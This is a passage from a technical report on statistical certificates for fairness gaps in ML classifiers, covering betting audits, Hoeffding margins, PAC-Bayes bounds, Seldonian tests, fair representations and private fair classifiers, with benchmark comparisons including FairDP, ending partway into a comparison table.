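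Betting is another way to check continuously. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) test whether a deployed model treats two groups equally. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, one per group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the groups' rates are equal. In that case, by a classical theorem, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the auditor can reject equality with 95% confidence, no matter when the auditor looks.

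To certify a gap below 0.10, the auditor has to reverse the bet, because a gambler who stays poor doesn't prove that the model is fair. In the reversed bet, the gambler can profit only if A's rate exceeds B's by less than 0.10. A second gambler makes the same bet with the groups swapped, and the auditor issues the certificate once both have reached $20. If the model approves 20% of each group and each gambler stakes 0.3 of their money per unit of payoff, each takes about 200 pairs on average to reach $20. With the Hoeffding margins, a single check would need 738 people per group, even if the measured gap were exactly 0. The bets need fewer people partly because decisions vary less at a 20% approval rate than at 50%.

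### A regulator with its own data

*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, by Segal and colleagues, uses held-out data that belong to the regulator. The regulator and the company run an encrypted calculation, so the regulator never sees the model and the company never sees the test data. The calculation counts the model's results for each group and checks two conditions:

- the measured gap is below the target τ;
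- every group has at least 2 × ln(2GY/δ) / (τ − measured gap)² people, where G is the number of groups and Y the number of labels.

The second condition rearranges the Hoeffding margin to give the number of people needed for the measured gap plus two margins to be at most τ. For equalized odds, every combination of group and label needs that many people.

With τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, certifying a model with a measured gap of 0 requires 4,060 people in each combination of group and label. Adult has only 1,770 women with a positive label, so no model could pass on equalized odds, even if the regulator had the entire dataset. The model that Segal and colleagues trained on Adult would have failed anyway, with a measured equalized-odds gap of 0.377. Among their six datasets, only CelebA, with 177,683 images, was large enough to certify a model for equalized odds at this target. The smaller group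 in LFW, another face dataset, has 559 images. The measured gap in error rates was 0.049, and the lowest target Segal and colleagues suggest for certifying the model is 0.2.

The guarantee is valid for one attempt. If a company can submit a new model after each failure, the regulator also has to divide δ by the number of attempts.

When the test data are public, Segal and colleagues propose randomly rotating, cropping or otherwise altering each image so that the company can't memorise the answers. They assume that a model with a small gap on altered images also has a small gap on new ones, which they tested but didn't prove. They tried to cheat their own test with a model that behaves fairly on images similar to the altered ones and unfairly on all others. To match the fair model's gap, the cheating model's accuracy had to drop from 91.4% to 81.9%.

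### Very small groups

Combining several attributes soon produces groups of a few dozen people. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that standard fairness measures often show violations in these small groups that are only noise, and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara's method uses Bayesian inference for small groups and, for large ones, a Wald test, which treats the sampling error as a bell curve. It also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to show unfairness.

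Suppose a model approves 3 out of 20 people in a group. The Hoeffding interval for the true approval rate runs from 0% to 45%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely runs from 5% to 36%, but it depends on that assumption and doesn't guarantee the same coverage over repeated samples. The exact binomial interval does guarantee it, and runs from 3% to 38%. Even so, a certificate that includes this group can hardly be below 0.3, and a group in the no-power zone has not passed a fairness test in any useful sense.

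### A valid check during training

An engineer can combine these results into a procedure that works with FairDP or any other training method.

1. Before training, decide which gap to certify and find the smallest group that counts for it. A margin of 0.05 for one group requires 738 people. In Adult, that means holding out 42% of the women with a positive label, which leaves fewer for training. Holding out 2,000 men with a positive label as well would bring the sum of the margins to 0.08.
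2. Lock these people away. For monitoring, use the training data, the mini-batch estimates or a second, smaller held-out sample, and treat the results as estimates. Certificates that remain valid on training data need the different methods of the next section.
3. Choose the stopping rule, including a minimum accuracy, and the number of models that may take the final check. One model can use the full δ = 0.05. Five candidates need δ = 0.01 each, which widens the margins by 20%.
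4. Run the check on the exact classifier that the bank will use, and count its decisions. For FairDP, this is the final ensemble.
5. Publish the limit together with the definition of the gap, the number of people and the approval rate in each group, δ, and the number of models checked. If the limit missed the target, publish that too. Training again and repeating the check on the same people would use up error probability that the engineer has already spent, so a new attempt needs new people or a share of δ reserved for it in step 3.

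## What other certificates can be built into training?

The procedure above holds out thousands of people's data from training, which is a serious loss for small groups. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this loss because they remain valid when computed on the training data.

### Minimising one's own bound

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper bound on how often a classifier drawn at random from a set makes mistakes. In the experiments of Bastian and colleagues, the classifiers are stumps, rules that compare one feature with one threshold, such as "approve if age is above 35". Each feature gets ten thresholds, so the six features used from the Adult dataset give 60 stumps. Training assigns the stumps weights that add up to 1. For each applicant, the randomised classifier draws one stump with probability equal to its weight and uses that stump's answer.

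The engineer has to fix the stumps and a set of starting weights, called the prior, before looking at the data. Here the prior is 1/60 for every stump. A quantity called the KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights:

KL = sum over stumps of trained weight × ln( trained weight / starting weight )

It is 0 if the weights haven't changed and ln(60), or 4.1, if one stump has all the weight. Now take one group with n people in the training data. Let q be the randomised classifier's positive rate on those people and p its true positive rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

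q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ ( KL + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The left side is 0 when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q, so the lowest and highest values of p that satisfy the inequality are lower and upper limits on the true rate.

This inequality holds for every possible set of weights at the same time, so the limits are still correct when training chooses the weights using the same people. The KL term makes the limits looser in return. Putting all the weight on the best of 60 stumps adds ln(60) to the numerator, the same amount as a union bound over 60 classifiers.

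Bastian and colleagues compute both limits for both groups, give each of the four an error probability of δ/4, and combine them:

gap ≤ max( upper_A − lower_B, upper_B − lower_A )

Suppose the training data are the size of Adult and the randomised classifier approves 10% of the women and 15% of the men. With δ = 0.05 and the largest possible KL of 4.1, the true rate is between 8.8% and 11.3% for women and between 14.0% and 16.1% for men. The gap is therefore at most 0.161 − 0.088 = 0.073, compared with 0.05 on the training data. A held-out sample of the same size would give a margin of 0.018 instead of 0.023, but it couldn't be used for training.

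According to Bastian and colleagues, Oneto, Donini and their co-authors derived the first PAC-Bayes bound on fairness in 2019 and 2020. It covers only equality of opportunity, and Bastian and colleagues extend it to other gaps for comparison. It adds one margin per group to the gap on the training data:

gap ≤ training gap + √( (KL + ln(4√n_A/δ)) / (2n_A) ) + √( (KL + ln(4√n_B/δ)) / (2n_B) )

In the example this gives 0.085. The newer bound is smaller because its limits are narrower for rates near 0% or 100%. The published version isn't always tighter, although Bastian and colleagues describe it that way. If both groups have a rate of 50%, the older margins add up to 0.0348 and the newer ones to 0.0356. This happens because the published version splits δ into four parts. Two parts are enough, since the inequality limits a group's rate from both sides at once, and with δ/2 per group the newer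 bound is never looser.

Oneto and colleagues also proposed weighting each classifier in proportion to e^(−γ × (error + λ × gap)), where γ and λ are settings and the error and gap come from the training data. The prior has the same form but uses the true error and the true gap. Nobody can compute this prior, but the bound depends on it only through its KL divergence from the trained weights, which a theorem limits. Bastian and colleagues found the method unstable when the set of classifiers is continuous.

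Their own method minimises the bounds directly:

(1 − λ) × upper limit on the error + λ × upper limit on the gap

The parameter λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, from accuracy alone at λ = 0 to fairness alone at λ = 1. Such algorithms are called self-bounding because the trained model comes with its own certificate. Training takes gradient steps on mini-batches, and the value computed on a single batch is only a rough guide to the bound. The engineer gets the certificate by putting the final weights and all the training data into the formula. Trying several values of λ doesn't loosen the bound, since the inequality covers all weights. Bastian and colleagues also try three families of weight distributions, each with its own prior. Keeping the best of the three does loosen the bound, because each prior gets only a third of δ.

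The assumptions are mild. The people in the training data must be independent draws from the population on which the bank will use the model, and nobody may use their data to choose the stumps or the prior. The theory handles two groups. It also applies to neural networks, but their KL can be very large, and with a KL of 10,000 the two margins in the older formula would add up to 0.95.

### From a random draw to a fixed vote

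A bank that wants one fixed model can use a weighted vote, which approves an applicant if the stumps in favour have more than half the weight. Averaging many classifiers can hide a gap in each of them, as the coin-flip example above showed, so the vote needs its own limit on the gap.

That limit comes from the identity that links a released model's rate to the average rate. Solved for the released rate, it reads

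released rate = (average rate − p_no) / (p_yes − p_no)

Here p_yes is the average chance that a randomly drawn stump approves someone whom the vote approves, and p_no is the same chance for someone whom the vote refuses. Both depend on the population, but the weights limit them. Let s be the smallest total weight with which one side can win the vote. A person whom the vote approves has at least s of the weight in favour, so p_yes is at least s. A person whom the vote refuses has at most 1 − s in favour, so p_no is at most 1 − s. The released rate is therefore at most (upper limit on the average rate)/s and at least (lower limit on the average rate − (1 − s))/s.

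The table applies this to the example with rates of 10% and 15%.

| Weights | s | Limit on the vote's gap |
|---|---|---|
| All on one stump | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 on one stump | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 on one stump | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Equal on 60 stumps | 0.5 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, the upper limit on each rate is twice the limit for the random draw, the classical factor of two. The certificate is tight only when one stump nearly decides the vote alone, so a bank that wants a useful certificate would end up using a very simple model.

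The other two weight distributions relax this. In the Gaussian one, each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. Multiplying all the weights by 10 doesn't change the vote, and it makes the noisy draws agree with the vote more often. But the KL is half the squared length of the weight vector, so it becomes 100 times larger. Bastian and colleagues look for the best compromise after the gradient steps. They set the smallest weights to 0, shift weight from small entries to large ones, and scale everything up, stopping each adjustment when the bound no longer improves. Gradient descent can't do this directly because the limits on p_yes and p_no depend on a discrete problem, finding the most even split of the weights into two sides.

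### Train, then test before release

A certificate can also act as a gate that a model has to pass before anyone may use it. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for such algorithms and called them Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a model behaves badly, and a tolerated probability δ. For fairness, g could be the model's gap minus 0.05. The algorithm a, which turns a dataset D into a model a(D), must satisfy

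Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the dataset is random here. The algorithm's designer has to prove once that the algorithm meets the condition, and a user who knows little statistics can then apply the algorithm. In the classification version, the user types g as an expression made of common statistics, such as a group's false positive rate. Thomas and colleagues used this version with five definitions of fairness, including the three gaps in this report.

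A Seldonian algorithm typically has three steps.

1. It splits the data at random into two parts, D1 and D2.
2. Candidate selection uses D1 to choose one model that should be accurate and also likely to pass the coming test.
3. The safety test computes an upper limit on g from D2. If the limit is at most 0, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split keeps the test data out of the selection step, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains, so the safety test is the single held-out check described in the previous section. The Seldonian method also accounts for this test during training. Suppose D2 is 40% of Adult, the target gap is 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding margins for 6,477 women and 13,060 men add up to 0.029, so a candidate passes only if its gap on D2 is at most 0.021. A model with a true gap of 0.021 would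 fail about half the time. If both approval rates are near 20%, the true gap has to be about 0.011 for a 95% chance of passing. Candidate selection uses the size of D2 and the form of the test, so it can aim for a gap of 0.011 instead of 0.05.

Returning no model always counts as fair, so an algorithm that never returns one meets the fairness condition but is useless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires consistency, which means that if a fair and non-trivial model exists, the probability that the algorithm returns one must approach 1 as the training data grow. The paper proves both properties for its algorithm, ELF, which limits the harm decisions do to people over time instead of a gap in the decisions themselves.

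The probability in the Seldonian condition covers all runs, including those that return nothing. Suppose every candidate that a bank's training can produce has a true gap of 0.051. The test passes at most 5% of them, so the condition holds, but every model the bank receives breaks the limit of 0.05. A δ of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of released models are fair. It roughly limits the share of released models that are unfair only if most runs return a model, so a regulator should ask how many runs returned nothing. The bank also needs a plan for those runs, because going back to its old model would mean using one that nobody has certified.

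Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on assumptions that are reasonable but false. The usual example is a t-test, which treats an average as if it followed a bell curve. In the example above, a t-test would need a margin of about 0.012 instead of 0.029, so many more candidates would pass. The approximation is good for thousands of people but can fail badly for small groups. If a model approves 2% of women and D2 contains 50 women, there is a 36% chance that it approves none of them. The t-test then gives women's approval rate a margin of 0 because the sample shows no variation, while Hoeffding's margin is 0.19.

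### Limiting what any later classifier could do

Fair representation learning needs a certificate that covers every classifier others may later build on the processed data. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) bases one on how well someone could guess a person's group from that data.

Let h be a program that guesses "A" or "B". Its balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of its success rates on the two groups, so guessing at random gives 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 1. Any loan classifier can double as such a program if approval counts as a guess of "A" and refusal as a guess of "B". It is right about A's members at A's approval rate, and about B's members at B's refusal rate, so

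BA = ½ × ( rate_A + 1 − rate_B ) = ½ + ½ × ( rate_A − rate_B )

Rearranged, rate_A − rate_B = 2BA − 1. If B has the higher rate, the same calculation works with the guesses swapped. No classifier can guess better than the best possible adversary, whose balanced accuracy is BA*, so for every classifier

gap ≤ 2BA* − 1

The limit can't be improved, because the best adversary is itself a classifier, and its gap is exactly 2BA* − 1.

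BA* is hard to compute. The best adversary guesses whichever group, A or B, a given representation is more common in. When a neural network produces the representations, practically every person gets a different list of numbers, so nobody can count how common each list is. Earlier methods trained an adversary instead, but a trained adversary may be worse than the best one, and the resulting limit would then be too low.

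Jovanović and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only a finite number of representations, called cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, and every classifier therefore has to treat them alike, so it is enough to count the members of each group in each cell. Suppose that 5,000 people from each group fall into three cells.

| Cell | Group A | Group B | Best guess is right | With margins |
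|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.625 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.667 | 0.71 |

The cells hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the people, so BA* = 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.60, and the gap is at most 0.20. This is easy to check by hand because three cells allow only eight classifiers, one for each way of approving or refusing the cells. None of the eight has a gap above 0.20. For example, approving cell 1 alone gives rates of 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.20, and approving cells 1 and 3 gives 70% for both groups.

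These counts come from a sample, so the certificate also needs margins for sampling error. FARE computes these margins in three stages and divides the total chance of error among the stages.

1. It limits each group's overall share of the population. If one group is rarer than the sample suggests, its members in a cell should count for more.
2. It computes an upper limit on the best guess's accuracy in every cell, using exact binomial intervals. This stage uses people who played no part in building the cells.
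3. It averages these upper limits over a third set of people and adds a Hoeffding margin, because the sizes of the cells are also estimates.

With 10,000 people in each of the three sets and a total error probability of 5%, the last column of the table has a weighted average of 0.638. The final margin raises it to 0.641, and the certificate is 2 × 0.641 − 1 = 0.28. With ten times as much data, the certificate would be 0.23.

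More cells make the representation more useful for prediction, but they also loosen the certificate, because the margins raise the accuracies in every cell. Suppose 10,000 people fall into 100 cells, with 50 people from each of the two groups in every cell. Knowing a person's cell doesn't help predict their group in this sample, but the certificate would be about 0.4.

To build the cells, Jovanović and colleagues use a decision tree, which splits people repeatedly by one feature at a time, and every final branch becomes a cell. In one of their trees, a single cell covers people over 24 who hold a bachelor's degree or higher and work in management, business or science. An ordinary tree chooses the splits that separate the labels best. FARE's tree minimises

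(1 − γ) × Gini(label) + γ × ( 0.5 − Gini(group) )

where Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a share p, so it is 0 in a cell where everyone is alike and 0.5 in an evenly mixed one. Take a cell in which 90% of the people repay, and set γ = 0.5. If the cell has equal numbers from both groups, it scores 0.09. If 90% of its members are from A, it scores 0.25, so the tree prefers the mixed cell.

The certificate holds for any population and any later classifier that uses only the cells as input. If a bank adds the applicant's postcode as an input, the limit no longer applies. For equality of opportunity or equalized odds, Jovanović and colleagues repeat the calculation among people with the same true label. This requires a known label, so only the demographic parity certificate covers prediction tasks that are not yet known.

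### A trained adversary with a safety test

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* combines FARE's goal with the Seldonian procedure. In its method, FRG, the user chooses δ and the largest acceptable gap in advance, whereas FARE reports whatever limit its cells allow. FRG works in three steps.

1. Using the first part of the data, it selects a representation that should pass the final test.
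2. It trains an adversary on the same part to guess people's group from the representation.
3. On the second part, it treats the adversary's guesses as decisions. It pairs people from the two groups, computes a t-test interval for the difference in rates, and returns the representation only if both ends of the interval are within the acceptable gap.

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the gap equals the absolute covariance between decision and group, divided by the variance of the group variable. Maximising this covariance therefore finds the classifier with the largest gap. In the loan example, the covariance is 0.015 and the variance is 0.25, so the gap is 0.06.

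FRG doesn't restrict the representation to cells, so it can keep more information. But its proof assumes the best possible adversary, while the experiments use one that training only approximates. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is −1 for half of group A, 1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. An adversary that can only compare the number with one threshold finds a gap of at most 0.5, for example by approving everyone above 0.5. A classifier that approves both −1 and 1 has a gap of 1. A neural network would easily find this pattern, but when a representation has hundreds of numbers, nobody can prove that the network has found the largest gap.

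The paper considered replacing the adversary with theoretical upper bounds on the worst gap. This would remove the assumption, but the paper found the bounds too loose to use. FRG is also quasi-Seldonian, a term from Thomas and colleagues, because it uses a t-test.

### Distance between the groups' own models

*Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents FairSmooth, a method much like FairDP. It trains a separate model for each group, averages the weights to get a shared model, and uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in its proof, though not for privacy. To score an applicant, FairSmooth adds random noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights, computes the model's output, and averages the outputs over 100,000 such draws.

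Smoothing averages a network's output over Gaussian noise added to its weights, which makes the output change slowly when the weights change. Two bell curves with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart overlap except for a share of at most d/(√(2π)σ). If the output lies between 0 and 1, moving the weights by d can therefore change its smoothed value by at most that amount, for any input and any network.

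With K groups, let d be the largest distance between two groups' weights. The shared weights are the average, so they are at most (K − 1)d/K away from any one group's weights. Together, these facts give FairSmooth's certificate:

difference between the shared model and group k's own model ≤ (K − 1)d / (√(2π) K σ)

With two groups, d = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the shared model's smoothed output for any member of a group is within 0.10 of the output of that group's own model.

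Jin and colleagues call this group fairness, based on an idea from earlier work that a shared model should serve each group about as well as a model trained for that group alone. The certificate doesn't limit any of the three gaps. If the groups' models are identical, d is 0 and the certificate is 0, but the shared model could still approve 74% of group A and 68% of group B, as in the loan example, or everyone in A and nobody in B.

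A small certificate can prove that a gap exists. Suppose A's own model approves 80% of A, B's own model approves 60% of B, and the certificate is 0.01. Each group's approval rate under the shared model is within 0.01 of its rate under its own model, so the gap between the groups under the shared model is between 0.18 and 0.22. In general, this gap differs from the gap between the groups' own-model rates by at most twice the certificate.

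Training also affects what the certificate means. The algorithm adds a penalty to the loss for the squared distance between the groups' weights:

total loss = sum of the groups' losses + α × sum of squared distances between their weights

The theorem describes the groups' models as optimal, but with this penalty they are the best compromise between accuracy and closeness. A large α brings the models closer together, which shrinks the certificate regardless of how well the shared model serves any group. To test the original idea, a bank would need to compare the shared model with models trained without the penalty, whose weights could be far from those of the shared model.

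The certificate also applies to the smoothed output, not to decisions made by applying a threshold to it. If B's own model gives everyone in B an output of 0.52 and the shared model gives them 0.48, the certificate could be 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, B's own model would approve everyone in B and the shared model would approve none of them.

### Private classifiers with a proved gap

Few methods offer both privacy and a proved limit on the fairness gap. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2024) compares 13 earlier methods for private and fair classification. Only three have theoretical guarantees for accuracy and fairness, and none of those three both works with any type of model and protects all of a person's data.

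Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's own method starts from a classifier that already satisfies differential privacy and corrects its decisions afterwards. They chose this order because adding noise to a fair model could make it unfair again. The algorithm estimates both groups' positive rates, adds Laplace noise to the estimates to protect privacy, and randomly changes decisions to move both groups to the midpoint. In the loan example, the rates are 0.74 for A and 0.68 for B, so the midpoint is 0.71. The algorithm keeps each approval in A with probability 0.71/0.74, or 96%, and overturns each refusal in B with probability 0.03/0.32, or 9.4%. This changes 3% of the decisions in each group. They prove that no method can close the gap with a smaller total of changes.

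If the estimated rates were exact, the gap would be 0. Otherwise, each group's final rate differs from the midpoint by at most the error in that group's estimate, so the gap is at most the sum of the two errors. If the bank estimates the rates from held-out groups the size of those in Adult and uses a privacy budget of 0.1 on each, the gap is at most about 0.02 at 95% confidence. This limit is far below any worst-case bound at ordinary noise levels, because the algorithm corrects the gap directly instead of relying on noise to limit it.

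Each applicant gets a new coin flip, so the guarantee, unlike FairDP's, covers the decisions that people actually receive. But the flip doesn't depend on whether an applicant would repay. After the correction, the model approves 55% of B's defaulters and 9.6% of A's, so the gap in approval rates between the two groups' defaulters grows from 0.40 to 0.45, while the demographic parity gap falls to 0.

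Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, study data that several organisations hold but can't pool, such as patient records in different hospitals. Each organisation sends noisy summaries to a central server twice, and the server combines them into a classifier. They prove a bound on the classifier's demographic parity gap that holds with high probability.

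The method builds on a known result about the most accurate classifier whose gap stays within a limit. This classifier estimates each person's chance of a positive label and compares it with a threshold that depends on the group:

threshold for group A = ½ + t/(2 × A's share), threshold for group B = ½ − t/(2 × B's share)

If the groups are equally large and t = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. The best t is the value closest to 0 that brings the gap within the limit. Each organisation uses half of its data to estimate the chances, and the server pools these noisy estimates. Each organisation then applies the pooled estimates to the other half and sends the server the noisy counts it needs to find t.

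Finding t privately is the harder part, because the algorithm has to know the gap at many possible values of t, and every answer reveals something about the data. With 1,024 values, one person could affect up to 1,024 counts, so each count would need a lot of noise. Xue and Yu arrange the counts in a binary tree. The top covers the whole range of scores, and each level below splits every interval in half. One person affects only one count per level, or about ten in all, and the algorithm can compute the gap at any t by adding up a few noisy counts. Noise can make the estimated gap go up where the true one can only go down, so a further step removes these increases. Xue and Yu also give a simpler algorithm without the tree for a single organisation.

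The proof assumes that the chance of a positive label changes smoothly with a person's features. The method estimates this chance by averaging over people with similar features. The noise it needs grows quickly with the number of features, so it suits data with few features. For example, if "similar" means within a tenth of a feature's range, each additional feature multiplies the noise by ten.

Both private methods require an applicant's group to make a decision, since two people with the same score can get different decisions if they belong to different groups. FairDP, FairSmooth and the weighted votes don't require it. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh note that whether to use group information depends on the problem, and in some settings a bank may not be allowed to use it.

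## How closely do certificates follow measured gaps?

Researchers test certificates in much the same way for every method. They train a model on public data, compute its certificate, and measure the gap between groups in the model's decisions on people not in the training data. How close the certificate comes to the measured gap depends a lot on the dataset.

### The benchmark datasets

| Dataset | People | Positive label | Share with positive label | Groups |
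|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 86,022 | admission | 27% | race (smaller group 18%) |
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | 24% | gender (33% women), race (14% non-white) |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | default | 22% | gender (smaller group 38%) |
| Medical expenditure | 15,839 | fewer than 10 medical visits | 82% | gender (48% and 52%), race (36% and 64%) |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | no new offence within two years | 53% | gender (20% and 80%), race (40% and 60%) |
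| German Credit | 1,000 | good credit | 70% | gender (31% and 69%), age (15% under 25) |

Tran and colleagues use the first three datasets, and Bastian and colleagues use Adult and the last three. The 2023 version of FairDP also includes Abalone, which describes 1,418 sea snails, with sex as the protected attribute. It can test a bound on a small sample, but it has nothing to do with fairness. The 2025 version includes UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Jovanović and colleagues test FARE on Health, medical data from a 2012 competition with age as the protected attribute, and on ACSIncome, US census data with sex as the protected attribute.

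Adult is by far the most popular of these datasets. It comes from the 1994 US census, so a model that does well on it has learned to predict who earned more than $50,000 in the early 1990s. *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) proposed replacements, including ACSIncome. Results on Adult also aren't always comparable, since Tran and colleagues give their models 41 features per person and Bastian and colleagues use 6.

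In the credit card data, the positive label is a default, so a positive decision is unfavourable to the customer, and the demographic parity gap compares how often the model flags men and women as future defaulters. The COMPAS label covers only recorded offences, so heavier policing of one group makes that group look more likely to reoffend. German Credit is so small that a 20% test set contains about 30 people under 25, and one changed decision moves their approval rate by about 0.033.

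On Adult, a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an accuracy of 76% and gaps of 0. A perfectly accurate model has a demographic parity gap of 0.19, because 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. A model with an accuracy near 76% and a tiny gap is therefore easy to build and not very useful.

### FairDP's gaps on Law School

A constant answer is 73% accurate on Law School. In the 2023 experiments, an ordinary private model had an accuracy of 87.1% and a demographic parity gap of 0.20, while FairDP had 83.6% and 0.149. FairDP's accuracy advantage over a constant answer and its parity gap were therefore both about a quarter smaller than the private model's. An engineer could reasonably prefer either model.

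The other methods in the comparison did worse. DPSGDF, a private training method meant to equalise accuracy across groups, had a gap of 0.23, which was larger than that of ordinary private training. Tran and colleagues also combined private training with the smoothing method of Jin and colleagues in two ways. One combination had an accuracy of 69.5%, and the other was 18.1% less accurate than FairDP. Both were less accurate than refusing every applicant, so their smaller gaps aren't very informative. The comparisons below leave out the smoothing method's certificate because it doesn't limit the gap between groups.

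Tran and colleagues also varied the group sizes. They removed people from the larger group's training data until that group was a chosen multiple of the smaller group's size, and left the test data unchanged. Keeping more of the larger group made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on any of the gaps. That is plausible, since FairDP weights the groups' copies equally.

### From "within 5%" to a margin

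The 2023 version describes its certificates as tight. On the credit card data, the certificate differed from FairDP's measured gap by less than 5%. It is unclear whether this means 5% of the gap or five percentage points. In the 2025 version, the gaps on this dataset are between 0.01 and 0.02, so 5% of the gap would be at most 0.001, while five percentage points would be several times the gap.

Either way, the close match isn't surprising. The 2023 certificate is in effect the training gap without a margin, and with a fairly small network and 30,000 people, the training gap is likely to be similar to the test gap. An upper limit should also rarely be too low, so a close match is the wrong goal for it.

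The 2025 version adds a margin, and the certificate moves away from the measured gap. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was 0.079 for a model without privacy, while FairDP's was 0.014 at a privacy budget of 0.5 and 0.025 at a budget of 2. Tran and colleagues show the certificates only in graphs, but the Monte Carlo error mentioned earlier was 0.0000437, or 0.1% of the certificate, which puts the certificate on Adult at about 0.044. Because 0.1% is rounded, the certificate could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.087.

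The margin accounts for the difference. For groups the size of those in Adult, the two Hoeffding margins add up to 0.018, and 0.025 + 0.018 = 0.043. For the credit card data, the two margins add up to 0.023, which is larger than the gaps themselves. If the certificate in the 2023 experiments had included this margin, it could have been within 5 percentage points of the gap, but not within 5% of the gap's value.

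A certificate of 0.044 is still useful because it is well below the gap of 0.079 in the model without privacy and far below the worst-case bound, which is 1 at these settings. It is two to three times the measured gap, but no valid certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality could come much closer with a sample of this size. Its confidence level remains doubtful because the certificate reuses the training data.

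Tran and colleagues also point out that their certificates are often lower than the gaps measured for competing methods. This is evidence that FairDP's models have small gaps, but judging how tight a certificate is requires comparing it with the gap measured for the same model.

### How the weight limit changes the gaps

Tran and colleagues tested four values of M, the limit on the length of the last layer's weights, at a privacy budget of 1.

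| Dataset | M | AUC | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equality-of-opportunity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Adult | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Adult | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| UTKFace | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
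| UTKFace | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| UTKFace | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.115 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| UTKFace | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.068 |

At M = 0.25 the models probably give nearly everyone the same answer, and on Adult the model with M = 0.5 does almost the same. Its accuracy is 0.76, which is what refusing everyone would achieve, and its gaps are close to 0. Its AUC is 0.77, so it ranks people with high incomes above the others most of the time, but nearly all its scores are below the threshold. A bank could lower the threshold to make the model useful, but it would then have to measure the gaps again.

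A small M probably has this effect because it limits the length of the weights. No embedding has a negative entry, so negative weights lower everybody's score. Most people in Adult have a negative label, so when the weights must be short, it is best to use their whole length to lower all the scores. A larger M leaves some length for telling people apart.

Even at M = 1, the gap of 0.027 can look small because the model gives so few people a positive decision. The model is about four percentage points more accurate than refusing everyone, so its correct positive decisions outnumber its wrong ones by about 4% of all people. If four out of five of its positive decisions are correct, about 7% of people receive one, and a gap of 0.027 means that roughly 7.6% of men and 4.9% of women do. Men would then receive a positive decision about one and a half times as often as women.

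On UTKFace the gaps rise much faster. Raising M from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 7 points of accuracy and increases the demographic parity gap from 0 to 0.087. On the credit card data, the gap increases only from 0 to 0.016 over the whole range of M, while accuracy goes from 0.78 to 0.81. Predicting that nobody defaults gives an accuracy of 0.78.

### Equalized-odds gaps that are too small

The last column of the table can't match its heading. FairDP defines the equalized-odds gap as the larger of two differences, one of which is the equality-of-opportunity gap, so the equalized-odds gap can never be the smaller of the two gaps. Yet it is smaller in every row where the gaps aren't 0. Averaging over several training runs can't explain this, because an inequality that holds in every run also holds for the averages.

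A plain average of the two differences doesn't match the table either. For Adult with M = 1, the difference among people with high incomes is 0.038, so the average would be at least 0.019, but the table has 0.011. The credit card data show the same mismatch at M = 0.5, where the corresponding values are 0.026 and 0.009.

An average weighted by how common each label is would fit these numbers. People with high incomes are 24% of Adult, so they would contribute 0.24 × 0.038, or about 0.009, and a difference of about 0.0025 among the others would account for the rest. Bastian and colleagues define equalized odds this way, and their equalized-odds gaps on Adult are also smaller than their equality-of-opportunity gaps. A signed average, like the one in AIF360, could also produce such numbers if the two differences had opposite signs.

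The equality-of-opportunity column is safer for a reader who wants the larger difference. On Adult with M = 1, the true maximum is at least 0.038, more than three times the equalized-odds figure. It is also unclear whether the paper's equalized-odds certificates apply to the larger difference.

### FairDP beside its rivals

The table compares certified and measured demographic parity gaps for three methods. The fourth column is the accuracy of giving everybody the same answer.

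| Classifier | Data and groups | Accuracy | One answer for all | Certified gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairDP, 2025 version | Adult, gender | 0.80 | 0.76 | about 0.044 | 0.014 to 0.027 |
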